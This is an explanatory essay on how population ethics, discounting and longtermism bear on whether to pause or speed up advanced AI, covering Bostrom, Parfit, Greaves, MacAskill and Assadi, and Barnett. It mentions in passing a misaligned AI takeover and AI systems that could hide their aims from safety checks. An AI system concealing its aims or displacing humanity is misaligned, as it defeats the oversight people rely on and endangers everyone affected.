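# How population ethics and longtermism change AI strategy

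## The moral views and the AI decisions they affect

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority today. Advanced AI might kill everyone, or it might greatly lengthen and improve human lives. Population ethics and longtermism matter to AI strategy because how much risk is worth taking depends partly on whether the interests of people who do not yet exist should count.

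In a simplified case, a developer has an advanced AI system ready and must decide whether to launch it now or wait a year. If it launches now, there is a 10 percent chance that the system kills everyone (the catastrophe probability). If it spends the year on safety work first, the chance falls to 9 percent.

Suppose first that all welfare counts, whoever has it and whenever they live. Waiting a year raises the probability that humanity has a future by one percentage point, and that future could hold vastly more people than are alive now. Waiting also delays whatever good the system would do by a year. If the future is long, the extra percentage point matters far more than the lost year, so the developer should wait unless the year brings dangers of its own.

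Now suppose that only people alive today count. They also gain from the extra point of safety, since a failed launch would kill them too. But they have only the rest of their own lives at stake, and some will die during the year of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million over the year. If a successful launch would have brought a cure for ageing, each of those people loses perhaps centuries of life. With the lifespans Bostrom assumes (an average of 40 more years without such a system and about 1,400 with it), launching now is slightly better for people alive today.

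Nobody in this disagreement has to dispute the 10 or the 9.

### Whose welfare counts

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The total view is an axiology that ranks outcomes by the total welfare they contain. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves writes this total as the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average lifetime welfare, with zero set at the point where a life stops being worth living. Adding a happy person therefore improves the world even if nobody else benefits. The best-known objection is that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any flourishing population, some larger population would be better even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The multiplication that produces this result also gives the far future its weight in arguments about AI, so the objection bears on those arguments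 too.

The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person, so extra people improve an outcome only if they raise the average. A critical-level view counts each life by how far its welfare is above or below a fixed threshold, so adding someone whose life is worth living but below the threshold makes the outcome worse. Greaves describes a series of impossibility theorems, each proving that no theory of which outcomes are better can satisfy all of a set of conditions that each look compelling on their own. A bad implication of one view is therefore only weak evidence for its rivals, since they have bad implications too.

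On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter because of how they affect particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives the intuition in Derek Parfit's words: "what is bad must be bad for someone". Versions of the view differ over who counts. In the AI timing debate, those who count are usually people alive now. Bostrom contrasts this with an impersonal view, on which people who may or may not come to exist also count.

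The view that only people alive now matter is hard to defend if taken literally, and Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of it. She compares two futures with equal numbers of people, none of them born yet. Everyone's life is blissful in one and hellish in the other. If only present people matter, the two futures are equally good, which is absurd. A more defensible version counts only the people who will exist whichever option is chosen. For a decision about launching AI, this version counts nearly the same people, because a large change in the world soon changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so few people born long afterwards would have existed either way. "People alive today" is therefore a serviceable shorthand for this version, although it is a poor theory on its own.

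A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. This priority can range from some extra weight to something close to absolute. Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that views with a very strong priority of this kind are less likely to support the claim that early human extinction would be bad. Someone who holds such a view would need more information than the pause example gives, because the numbers 10 and 9 do not specify how much suffering follows a successful launch or a failed one.

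### A thousand years and no children

The difference between the total and person-affecting views is easiest to see in a case from Parfit's unfinished paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). In this case, people discover how to live for a thousand years, by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends after they have all died. Was that bad, and did they act wrongly?

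On a strict person-affecting view, the answer to both questions is no. The people who made the choice gained centuries of life, and no children lost out, since they never existed. Parfit states this reasoning as two principles. The Narrow Telic Principle is that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one, and the Narrow Deontic Principle is that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. On the total view, the long-lived generation may have given up almost everything of value. Parfit sides with the total view on this question. He thinks the end of history would likely be very much worse, given what later people could achieve over the next million or billion years, and he calls the two principles "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so.

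The case is uncomfortably similar to the AI choice. Bostrom's successful launch also gives existing people lifespans of more than a thousand years, and launching also risks the loss of everyone who would have come later. One important difference is that existing people share the risk of humanity ending in the AI case, and if it happens they don't get long lives.

Parfit's main argument against the principles starts with smaller cases. Clare can conceive a child now who will have a disease and die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. Yet conceiving now would be worse for nobody, because the child who dies at forty would have a life well worth living and would otherwise never exist. Parfit named this the Non-Identity Problem, and it also applies to large policies. A cheap energy policy that causes deadly floods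 centuries later also changes who is alive then, so the people the floods kill owe their existence to the policy. If the policy is still wrong, an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone.

Parfit reports that some philosophers still keep the strict principles. He says many others hold a two-tier view, on which there are reasons to avoid such effects, but weaker reasons than if the effects made particular people worse off.

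Clare's case also differs from extinction, because Clare has one child either way, while extinction changes the number of people. Someone can think Clare should wait and still deny that it is better, in itself, for more happy people to exist. Parfit says that cases with different numbers of people raise the hardest questions and that people disagree about them. Defenders of person-affecting views can therefore drop the strict principles and keep only neutrality about adding people.

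Neutrality is difficult to state. Greaves gives an argument from the philosopher John Broome. If adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then a world where she has a welfare level of 5 and one where she has a level of 100 are both as good as the original. Those two worlds must then be equally good, and plainly they are not. A defender can reply that worlds with different people in them are incomparable instead of equal. But then adding one person whose arrival turns everyone else's bliss into hell would not make the world worse, which is no easier to accept. Many people keep the intuition despite these problems.

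### Happy lives and miserable lives

Greaves quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for the intuition, that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Almost nobody is also neutral about making miserable people. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create a man named Zeke, who would live for sixty years with suffering and no happiness. Pressing the button would clearly be wrong because of what Zeke would suffer.

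Together, the two judgements form the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is no moral requirement to create happy people for the sake of their happiness, but there is a requirement not to create miserable ones. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* specifies that the claim is about reasons that require an act, not reasons that merely make it commendable. A miserable life here is one in which the bad outweighs the good for the person living it.

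The asymmetry is hard to justify because its defenders must explain why the suffering in a possible life counts against creating it, while the happiness in another possible life does not count in favour. McMahan, in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, argues that the asymmetry rests on an ad hoc claim about how good and bad states have value. He finds a general moral difference between harming and benefiting more plausible, but that supports only a weaker asymmetry, which concedes some reason to create lives worth living. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also call the asymmetry surprisingly difficult to defend in theory, despite its popularity among non-utilitarian philosophers.

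Under the weaker asymmetry, there is still some reason to create happy lives, so extinction is a huge loss if the future could contain trillions of them. Under the full asymmetry, possible miserable lives count against a future, but possible happy lives add nothing in its favour. Preventing extinction then matters mainly for the sake of people already alive, while preventing a future full of suffering matters for everyone who would live in it. This brings a person-affecting thinker close to a suffering-focused one, but the person-affecting thinker still counts the happiness of living people in full. The prospect of a cure for ageing is therefore a strong reason for the person-affecting thinker to want faster AI development, and a much weaker reason for the suffering-focused one.

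### Pure time preference

Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. It differs from other reasons for discounting, such as the expectation that later people will be richer and benefit less from an extra pound. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK government's guidance for comparing costs and benefits over time, the standard rate of 3.5 percent a year consists of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 1 for the risk of an unforeseen catastrophe and 2 for rising wealth. For effects on health and life, the guidance drops the wealth component, which leaves 1.5 percent.

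Small rates have large effects over long periods. At a constant annual rate ρ, welfare that arrives t years from now has weight e^(−ρt). A stream of one unit of welfare a year, lasting for ever, then adds up to

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) dt = 1/ρ.

At a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, constant welfare that lasts forever is worth 1/0.015, or about 67, undiscounted years of the same welfare. Everything after the thousandth year contributes about eleven minutes of that total.

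The case for the pause depends on the discount rate. Without discounting, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a very long future far outweighs a year's delay. At a rate of 1.5 percent, the same increase in the chance of an endless constant future is worth eight months of welfare, so a year's delay becomes a serious loss. Someone who accepts the total view but discounts at this rate may end up closer to someone who counts only the living than to someone who holds the total view without discounting. In practice, longtermism needs a rate of pure time preference at or very near zero.

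Bostrom calls a discount rate of 1.5 percent "low" and 3 percent "medium". These are rates of pure time preference, since he models the risk of death separately. Both are above the range of 0 to 1 percent that the Treasury's guidance cites as plausible for pure time preference. At the guidance's chosen rate of 0.5 percent, the endless stream is worth 200 years, compared with 67 at 1.5 percent. Bostrom's rates and the Treasury's are not fully comparable, because he is modelling how people value their own later years, where impatience raises fewer questions of fairness between generations.

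The UK figure is disputed. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, recommend keeping it at 0.5 percent but acknowledge that some accounts of welfare require zero. The policy centre CETEx recommends zero. The usual argument for zero is impartiality, since a headache hurts as much in one century as in another. But economists have argued that a zero rate would require the present generation to save an implausibly large share of its income for people who will probably be richer.

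### Extinction and existential risk

An existential catastrophe can leave humans alive. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Greaves gives examples of the second kind: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

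Conversely, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe if intelligent and sentient successors replace it and live well. Greaves includes artificial intelligence among the possible successors. For someone who counts only people alive today, the successors' good lives would not make up for those people's deaths if they die in the process.

The definition therefore relies on a moral view, because how much "potential" a catastrophe destroys depends on what would have been good about the future. Greaves points out that people who do not regard extinction as very bad can still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe on the largest scale.

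### Speed, priorities and the facts they depend on

Moral views affect two decisions in AI strategy: whether to speed up, slow down or pause development, and which risks to work on first. People who agree on the first may still disagree on the second. A total utilitarian and a suffering-focused thinker might both support a one-year pause, but the total utilitarian might want to use it to work on whatever most threatens the future's total welfare, while the suffering-focused thinker might want to work on preventing futures in which AI makes vast suffering possible. Someone who counts only people alive today would focus on dangers that could arise within those people's lifetimes. If medicine extended those lifetimes to a thousand years, these dangers would include a dictatorship centuries from now.

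Both decisions depend on whose welfare counts, how suffering weighs against happiness, and the rate of pure time preference. These are moral questions that no safety test or clinical trial will settle. The decisions also depend on empirical estimates, mainly of the current probability of catastrophe, how fast safety work lowers it, and the medical benefit of a successful launch. These estimates are uncertain enough that Bostrom runs his calculations with starting risks from 1 to 99 percent.

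A change in the facts can reverse a verdict even when the moral view stays the same. If an early launch had no medical benefit, people alive today should wait for the risk to fall to 9 percent, because launching early would no longer save any of them. On the undiscounted total view, waiting is right even if the year of safety work cuts the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so long as the future would last much more than ten thousand years at a steady level of welfare. The verdict on that view depends far more on whether pausing reduces the risk at all. If the careful developer's pause gives a reckless developer the lead and the risk rises from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, concern for the far future becomes a reason to launch.

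## Bostrom's astronomical waste argument and the maxipok rule

Bostrom argued for putting safety ahead of speed more than twenty years before his calculations about people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with the loss caused by delay. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars now shining on empty space to support vast numbers of people with good lives, and each year before that civilisation spreads is a year without those people. Bostrom argues that anyone moved by this loss should care much more about whether humanity ever settles the stars than about when, even though the loss looks like a reason for haste.

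### How many lives a delay costs

Bostrom counts the lives that the Virgo Supercluster could support. This is the group of galaxies that includes our own, and he takes it to contain about 10^13 stars. He borrows an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and puts the human brain at 10^17 or fewer. If a simulated brain has experiences like ours, the number of people who could be alive at once is

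10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38.

If space colonization could support 10^38 people at a time, each living for about a century, then delaying it by a century loses 10^38 potential lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10^9 seconds, so about 3 × 10^28 potential lives are lost per second of delay, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeats the count with biological humans only. If an average star supports ten billion people, 10^23 people could live at once, and each second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives. The physicist Milan Ćirković had made a much larger estimate of 10^46 lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom thinks it unsuitable as a lower bound because no known technology comes close to using all the energy it assumes.

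These are people who would never exist, so the loss matters only on views that value extra happy lives. The total view is the obvious example, but Bostrom thinks many others qualify. A view can include friendship, beauty or noble character among the things that make a life good, as long as it doesn't count one person's welfare for less because many other people are also happy. A view also qualifies if only a significant part of what it values adds up this way across people. The average view does not qualify.

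### Why safety still comes first

A delay loses only the years it lasts, whereas a catastrophe loses all the years that would have followed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Bostrom therefore estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

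He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let T be the number of years for which the settled region could support life, p the probability that humanity gets that far, and Δ the increase in that probability from waiting. If every year of settlement is equally good, going ahead now has an expected value of pT years, and waiting d years first has an expected value of (p + Δ)(T − d). These are equal when

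d = ΔT / (p + Δ).

If T is one billion years and Δ is 0.01, d is at least 10 million years, because p + Δ cannot exceed 1. In the pause example, where the chance of survival rises from 90 to 91 percent, d is about 11 million years. A longer future would justify a longer wait.

The number of lives per year cancels out of this calculation, so the break-even delay is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10^38 people, 10^23 people, or the population of one planet. It depends on how long the future lasts. For the one-year pause to be worthwhile, a steady future would need to last only a little over 91 years.

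The astronomical numbers matter when Bostrom compares reducing existential risk with other good causes, such as relieving poverty. Because of them, he says standard utilitarians should make reducing this risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

Pure time preference changes the result far more than population does. At the UK Treasury's rate of 0.5 percent a year, the same one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of about two years.

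### What the paper says about person-affecting utilitarians

Bostrom also asks what utilitarians should do if they believe their obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. He argues that in practice these obligations are mainly to people who exist now, because actions that greatly change the future also change who is born.

Bostrom's answer depends on whether anyone now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space. If nobody could, extinction would cut an average of 40 years from the lives of each of the roughly six billion people then alive. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore prevent 60 million of these early deaths in expectation. Bostrom puts this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else.

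Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to rule out breakthroughs that would let some living people reach that future. People forecast technology badly, so he suggests giving such breakthroughs at least a 1 percent chance. How much those people would gain is harder to say. Extra money does little for the welfare of people who are already rich, but advanced technology might turn resources into much longer lives and much greater mental capacities. If there is no ceiling on those benefits, even a 1 percent chance of them could outweigh the 40 years.

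A person-affecting utilitarian who accepts this wants humanity to survive and the people alive now to live long enough to share in the result. The second aim is a reason for speed, since people die of old age during any delay. Bostrom concludes that the total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, while the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from ageing against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

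In 2003 Bostrom did not work out where that balance lies. His 2026 paper works it out for existing people, but he says in it that he set aside the corresponding analysis from the impersonal view and might never do it. The 2026 results therefore don't replace the 10-million-year estimate, which answers a different moral question.

### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

The argument supports maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom first stated the rule in 2002 and restated it in 2013. It simplifies decisions because someone deciding whether to launch an AI system can ask which option makes catastrophe less likely, without ranking all the futures in which humanity survives.

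Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that this simplification leaves out some ways to improve the far future. He distinguishes speeding up history from changing its direction, which he calls a trajectory change. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later, so Edison mostly brought the benefits forward. But a different group of men could easily have written a different US Constitution, and its effects might have lasted for centuries. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but smaller improvements to values or institutions could also last into the far future. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to care about all of these, but it doesn't show that preventing catastrophes is the best way to help.

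Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best". A philosopher could stop there, he said, "having achieved perfect sterility". He added that the worst trajectories already count as existential catastrophes. In an interview with UnHerd, he said that a collapse followed by recovery after hundreds or thousands of years might not count as one, because the damage would not be permanent.

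He also accepted that maxipok is more useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many futures in between are about equally likely, people need a more complicated calculation. One reason he gave for expecting this split was that civilisations that are good enough might keep improving until they come close to the best possible.

### Futures that fall between the extremes

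Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a paper that argues in detail against this assumption, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi. The paper defines Dichotomy as the claim that almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do could produce a future in between.

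They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With b for doing nothing and x for the action, the gain is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term is the value of making catastrophe less likely. The second, which maxipok leaves out, is the value of making the future better if catastrophe is avoided.

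Their example is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this risk from 1 percent to zero, but it would also bring permanent authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a future without that government is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and authoritarian control subtracts 5. The world government makes the future worse overall, yet anyone who follows maxipok should support it.

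A defender of Dichotomy could argue that surviving civilisations will eventually work out what is good and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear the arguments. A subtler defence is that people can spend only so much on their own comfort, so even those with a weak wish to do good might eventually devote most of an enormous fortune to it. MacAskill and Assadi respond that some selfish wishes, such as wanting to live as long as possible, have no natural limit. People's moral aims might also be mistaken, and they could spend the fortune on temples to a favoured god.

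Another defence is that value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion free and happy people in the solar system would already be close to the best possible future, almost any decent future would be too. But a similar limit on badness is hard to believe, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi point out that there are about 10^22 reachable star systems. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as the best possible future, while horrors could fill every reachable system, even a tiny chance of the worst future would make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted that conclusion would have little reason to follow maxipok.

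Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than any ordinary use, because a future that missed it would be close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best use is that much better, but argue that Dichotomy could be false even if it is, because different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that pursue the best use controlled a third of the resources, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

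This objection is the most persuasive of the four because it works on many different theories of value, but it depends on how many groups there are. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that with a vast number of independent territories, the good and bad ones would average out. The total would then be hard to change, and people could mainly affect whether humanity survived long enough to spread.

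### Whether early choices last

Even if surviving futures vary widely, present choices affect them only if the effects last. Most political victories fade within a few centuries. MacAskill and Assadi think that the coming century may be different, and that some permanent settlement of values, institutions or power is at least as likely as extinction.

One reason is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans do. A ruler or an assembly could task AGI systems with enforcing a constitution. Unlike human officials, who die and change their minds, these systems could keep exact copies of themselves in many places and check each copy against the original. The other reason is distance. If a group can defend its star system even against a much stronger attacker, the first division of space could last indefinitely.

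Shorter-lived arrangements could have permanent effects if they survive until AGI arrives. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures ten years in power, uses them to secure twenty more, and reaches AGI before the twenty years end.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025, argues that surviving futures deserve more attention. It compares Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, with Flourishing, the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. If Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent of the best possible value, the expected value of the future is 8 percent of the best possible. Removing all existential risk would raise it to 10 percent, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80 percent.

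The comparison shows how much there is to gain but not how easy the gains are to get. Beckstead, who shares much of Forethought's outlook, warned in 2013 that a problem's size is only a weak reason to work on it.

Several replies to *Against Maxipok* defend the rule on practical grounds. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. The test is whether people make better decisions by following it than by following something else, and in this commenter's view MacAskill and Assadi have not shown that their alternative would do better. The same commenter suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most permanent mistakes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Those mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would cover them.

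Maxipok is still a reasonable first approximation given these replies, but they don't justify using it in cases like the world government, where a measure that lowers the risk of extinction also does permanent damage of another kind.

### What this changes in AI work

Preventing a misaligned takeover is important on either approach. The two differ on work that does little to prevent catastrophe but could still shape what follows. For MacAskill and Assadi, this includes work on the values developers give the first AGI systems, the legal treatment of digital minds, and whether one company or country ends up dominant. They propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent.

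Some of their proposals aim to postpone irreversible decisions. Governments could delay AGI by agreeing to limit computing power, write treaties that lapse unless renewed, or temporarily ban claims to resources in space. Others aim to improve the decisions themselves, for instance by spreading power more widely or encouraging moral debate before anything becomes permanent.

This also affects the one-year pause. Suppose waiting leaves the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent but gives governments time to agree on better institutions for controlling AI. If this makes surviving futures 1.1 percent better on average, it is worth about as much as cutting the risk to 9 percent. A pause could also be worse than launching immediately. Suppose it cuts the risk to 9 percent, but enforcing it creates a permanent authority that makes surviving futures 2 percent worse. If a surviving future would otherwise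 be worth 100, the pause is worth 0.91 × 98, or about 89, compared with 90 for an immediate launch.

Nobody can measure a 1 or 2 percent change in the value of the future. People can also disagree about whether a given change is an improvement, which is less of a problem with extinction. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* saw this as an advantage of the maxipok rule, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world long before they agreed on which values to make permanent.

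### Danger while waiting

Bostrom's 10-million-year figure leaves out other disasters that could happen during the wait. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else apart from AI together have a probability h of causing an existential catastrophe in any given year. If waiting raises the chance of surviving the launch from p to p + Δ, the break-even delay is approximately

d = ln(1 + Δ/p) / h.

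For the improvement from 90 to 91 percent, an annual background risk of 0.1 percent gives a break-even delay of about 11 years. At 0.01 percent, it is about 110 years. Waiting 10 million years would be worthwhile only if the background risk were at most about one in a billion per year.

A one-year pause easily passes this test, but a pause of a century might not. The formula also holds background danger constant from year to year, but some dangers grow with technical progress, and a broad enough pause would slow their growth too.

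A related objection is that humanity's future may be much shorter than the argument assumes. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses background risk in *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview, along with the "time of perils" hypothesis that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. If every century instead brought a 10 percent chance of extinction, forever, humanity could expect to last about a thousand more years. Raising the chance of survival now by one percentage point would then add about ten expected years, instead of 10 million.

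Longtermists can reply that spreading to other star systems would protect humanity from disasters on a single planet, and that advanced AI might help prevent the rest. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the UnHerd interview, reports Bostrom's view that AGI could help protect against threats from biology and nanotechnology. This view supports his argument's assumption of a long future, but it also makes waiting riskier, because if AI would end the dangerous period, each year without it prolongs that period.

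### A pause that becomes permanent

A pause could also last forever. If people never developed advanced AI and therefore never left Earth, they might live comfortably until the planet became uninhabitable. By Bostrom's definition, this could still be an existential catastrophe, because most of humanity's potential would be lost. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* summarises him as saying that never building AGI would be tragic, and that society might now go too far and cause this, though it probably won't.

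If such a future has almost no value compared with a successful launch, even a small chance of it matters. A pause that raises the chance of survival from 90 to 91 percent would lose its entire benefit if it had a 1.1 percent chance of becoming permanent.

A temporary ban could become a lasting one in several ways. If the law allows development to resume only after someone proves a system safe, developers may never produce that proof, particularly for systems that might be able to hide their aims. Hardware may also keep improving during the ban, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which would give governments a reason to extend the ban.

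Some past moratoriums have led to permanent bans, while others were lifted. Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and later abandoned nuclear power. Biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments within about a year, after agreeing on safety precautions.

A long ban would also get harder to enforce. Better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a given AI system, so inspectors who now need to watch a limited number of large data centres might eventually need to watch ordinary computers. Doing this worldwide could require a government much like the one in MacAskill and Assadi's example. Some of the surveillance and distrust could remain even after the ban ended. Bostrom's sum also depends on the people who finally launch building as good a civilisation as people would today, which nobody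 can promise after thousands of years of cultural change.

Supporters of a pause have a good reply on the total view, which is that an indefinite pause need not be permanent. A 300-year ban would take up a negligible part of a billion-year future, so very little of the future's value would be lost, apart from the effects of background risk and lasting political damage. To destroy most of that value, a ban would have to last for a large part of the billion years, and no human institution has come close to lasting that long. MacAskill and Assadi's case for permanent institutions also relies heavily on AGI to enforce them, and a world that had banned AGI would not have AGI to enforce the ban.

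Governments might also abandon a pause rather than accept worldwide surveillance. In that case, the pause is more likely to collapse than to become permanent. A collapse would be dangerous too, because a less careful developer might be the first to restart.

Some of the remaining risk depends on how the pause is designed. An expiry date, a realistic condition for restarting, and permission to continue research on safe systems make it less likely that a temporary pause will continue by default. The risk of a permanent pause is therefore a serious objection to an open-ended worldwide ban, but a much weaker objection to a one-year pause for safety work.

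### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Bostrom says that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. Taken literally, this kind of reasoning has strange results. His smaller estimate is a population of 10^23 biological people, which over a billion years comes to about 10^30 lives. A policy that raised the chance of that future by one in 10^20 would be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. Few people would want a government to sacrifice its whole population for such a chance, especially when the 10^30 figure rests on guesses about technology nobody has built.

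Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. One response is to put an upper limit on value, so that a small enough chance of a gain can never justify a large certain loss. Forethought describes two difficulties with this. First, the best action today could depend on how well people lived in ancient societies or how well aliens live now, since their welfare would determine how close the universe already is to the limit. Second, if the universe already contains a great many beings, anything humans do changes the total only slightly. For small changes, a bounded theory gives nearly the same advice as an unbounded one, so the limit might not prevent fanaticism in practice.

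The problem is less serious for the choice between safety and speed. The number of future lives cancels out of that calculation. The pause example involves a change of one percentage point, well within the range of risks that governments already act on. A total utilitarian could reject every estimate of life in other galaxies and still favour the pause if humanity had a few thousand good years ahead.

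Fanaticism becomes a problem again when the supposed benefit of waiting is extremely small. If a pause is expected to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in 10^20, nobody could tell whether it would lower or raise the risk, because even a slight chance of helping a reckless developer would cancel the benefit. Even a claimed reduction of one percentage point needs evidence that a year of safety work would reduce the risk by about that much, and the size of the future is not evidence of that.

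## Barnett's objection: AI successors and the case for delay

Bostrom argues for safety over speed by comparing a long future with no future. An asteroid that killed everyone would fit that comparison, because nobody would build anything afterwards. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an AI takeover might not fit it, because the AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could go on to settle the stars themselves.

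Barnett uses this difference to present supporters of delay with a dilemma. They might object to a takeover because it would destroy the value of the long future, but on the total view a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth as much as a human one. Or they might object because a takeover would kill the people alive now, but then those people's other interests count too, including their interest in an early cure for ageing, and delay would seriously harm those interests. Barnett suspects that many supporters of delay really want the human species to survive for its own sake, a goal that he thinks neither utilitarianism nor concern for individuals requires.

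### How Barnett developed the argument

Barnett's early version, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, gives separate verdicts for three moral views. He defines unaligned AIs as systems that do not share human preferences, and alignment work as efforts to make AI systems share them. He thinks alignment work and delaying AI for its sake are both plausibly close to neutral on the total view, and both clearly valuable on "human species preservationism". For people who care mainly about the current generation, he thinks alignment work is clearly valuable, but delay is probably harmful if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three, a threshold he takes from work by the economist Chad Jones. Barnett rejects species preservationism, the only one of the three views that clearly supports a long delay.

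In a later post, Barnett made a narrower claim against what he called the standard case for delay. He accepted that a utilitarian could argue consistently for delay by showing that AI successors would not be conscious, or that a takeover would cause immense suffering. But he complained that people who make the standard case rarely offer such evidence. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't settle whether the evidence exists.

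He also concedes that living people should want a delay if AI is very likely to kill them, and that a brief pause might benefit them if it made AI much safer, though he doubts that it would. In replies to critics, he called human extinction a devastating tragedy but denied that it would be an astronomical loss, since civilisation would continue without humans.

### How much an AI civilisation would have to be worth

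Let v be the expected welfare in the civilisation that follows a takeover, as a fraction of the welfare a human-controlled civilisation would have produced. If v is 0, the future contains no net welfare; if v is 1, the two civilisations are equally good on the total view; and if v is negative, suffering outweighs happiness.

Suppose a pause lowers the probability of replacement by Δ, and either civilisation would last T years. The gain from the pause, measured in years of human-controlled civilisation, is

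Δ(1 − v)T.

In the pause example Δ is 0.01. With a future of one billion years, the gains are as follows.

| v | Gain from the lower risk, in years |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15 million |
| 0 | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 5 million |
| 0.9 | 1 million |
| 0.999999 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −5 million |

The pause itself loses about one year, so on the total view it is worthwhile unless v is above roughly 0.9999999. If the future lasts only 10,000 years, the threshold is about 0.99.

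Barnett's objection therefore defeats Bostrom's argument only if AI welfare has equal weight and AI successors would produce practically as much welfare as a human-controlled civilisation, or more. He gives some reasons they might produce more. Aligned AI might make a small human population very rich, while unaligned AI systems might be far more numerous. Humans might also protect wild land that AI systems would use for data centres full of conscious minds.

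Barnett recommends suspending judgement because nobody knows whether v is above or below 1. But uncertainty about v doesn't make the pause neutral. With a billion-year future, the pause is close to neutral only if the expected value of v is almost exactly 1. On any other estimate, pausing is either much better or much worse than not pausing. Someone who thinks every estimate is baseless could reasonably turn to the interests of people alive now, but they would then no longer be using the total view to make this decision.

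A failed launch might also leave no successors. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* warned that a weak AI system might cause extinction before anyone had built one capable of continuing civilisation. If one failure in ten left nothing, and the other nine left civilisations exactly as good as ours, v would be 0.9 and the pause would still be worth a million years.

### Whether the successors would be conscious

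If welfare requires conscious experience and AI systems have none, then v is 0 no matter how much they build. Barnett thinks consciousness probably arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. He adds that many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way. Even a system that wanted only to make paperclips might feel satisfaction when it made one.

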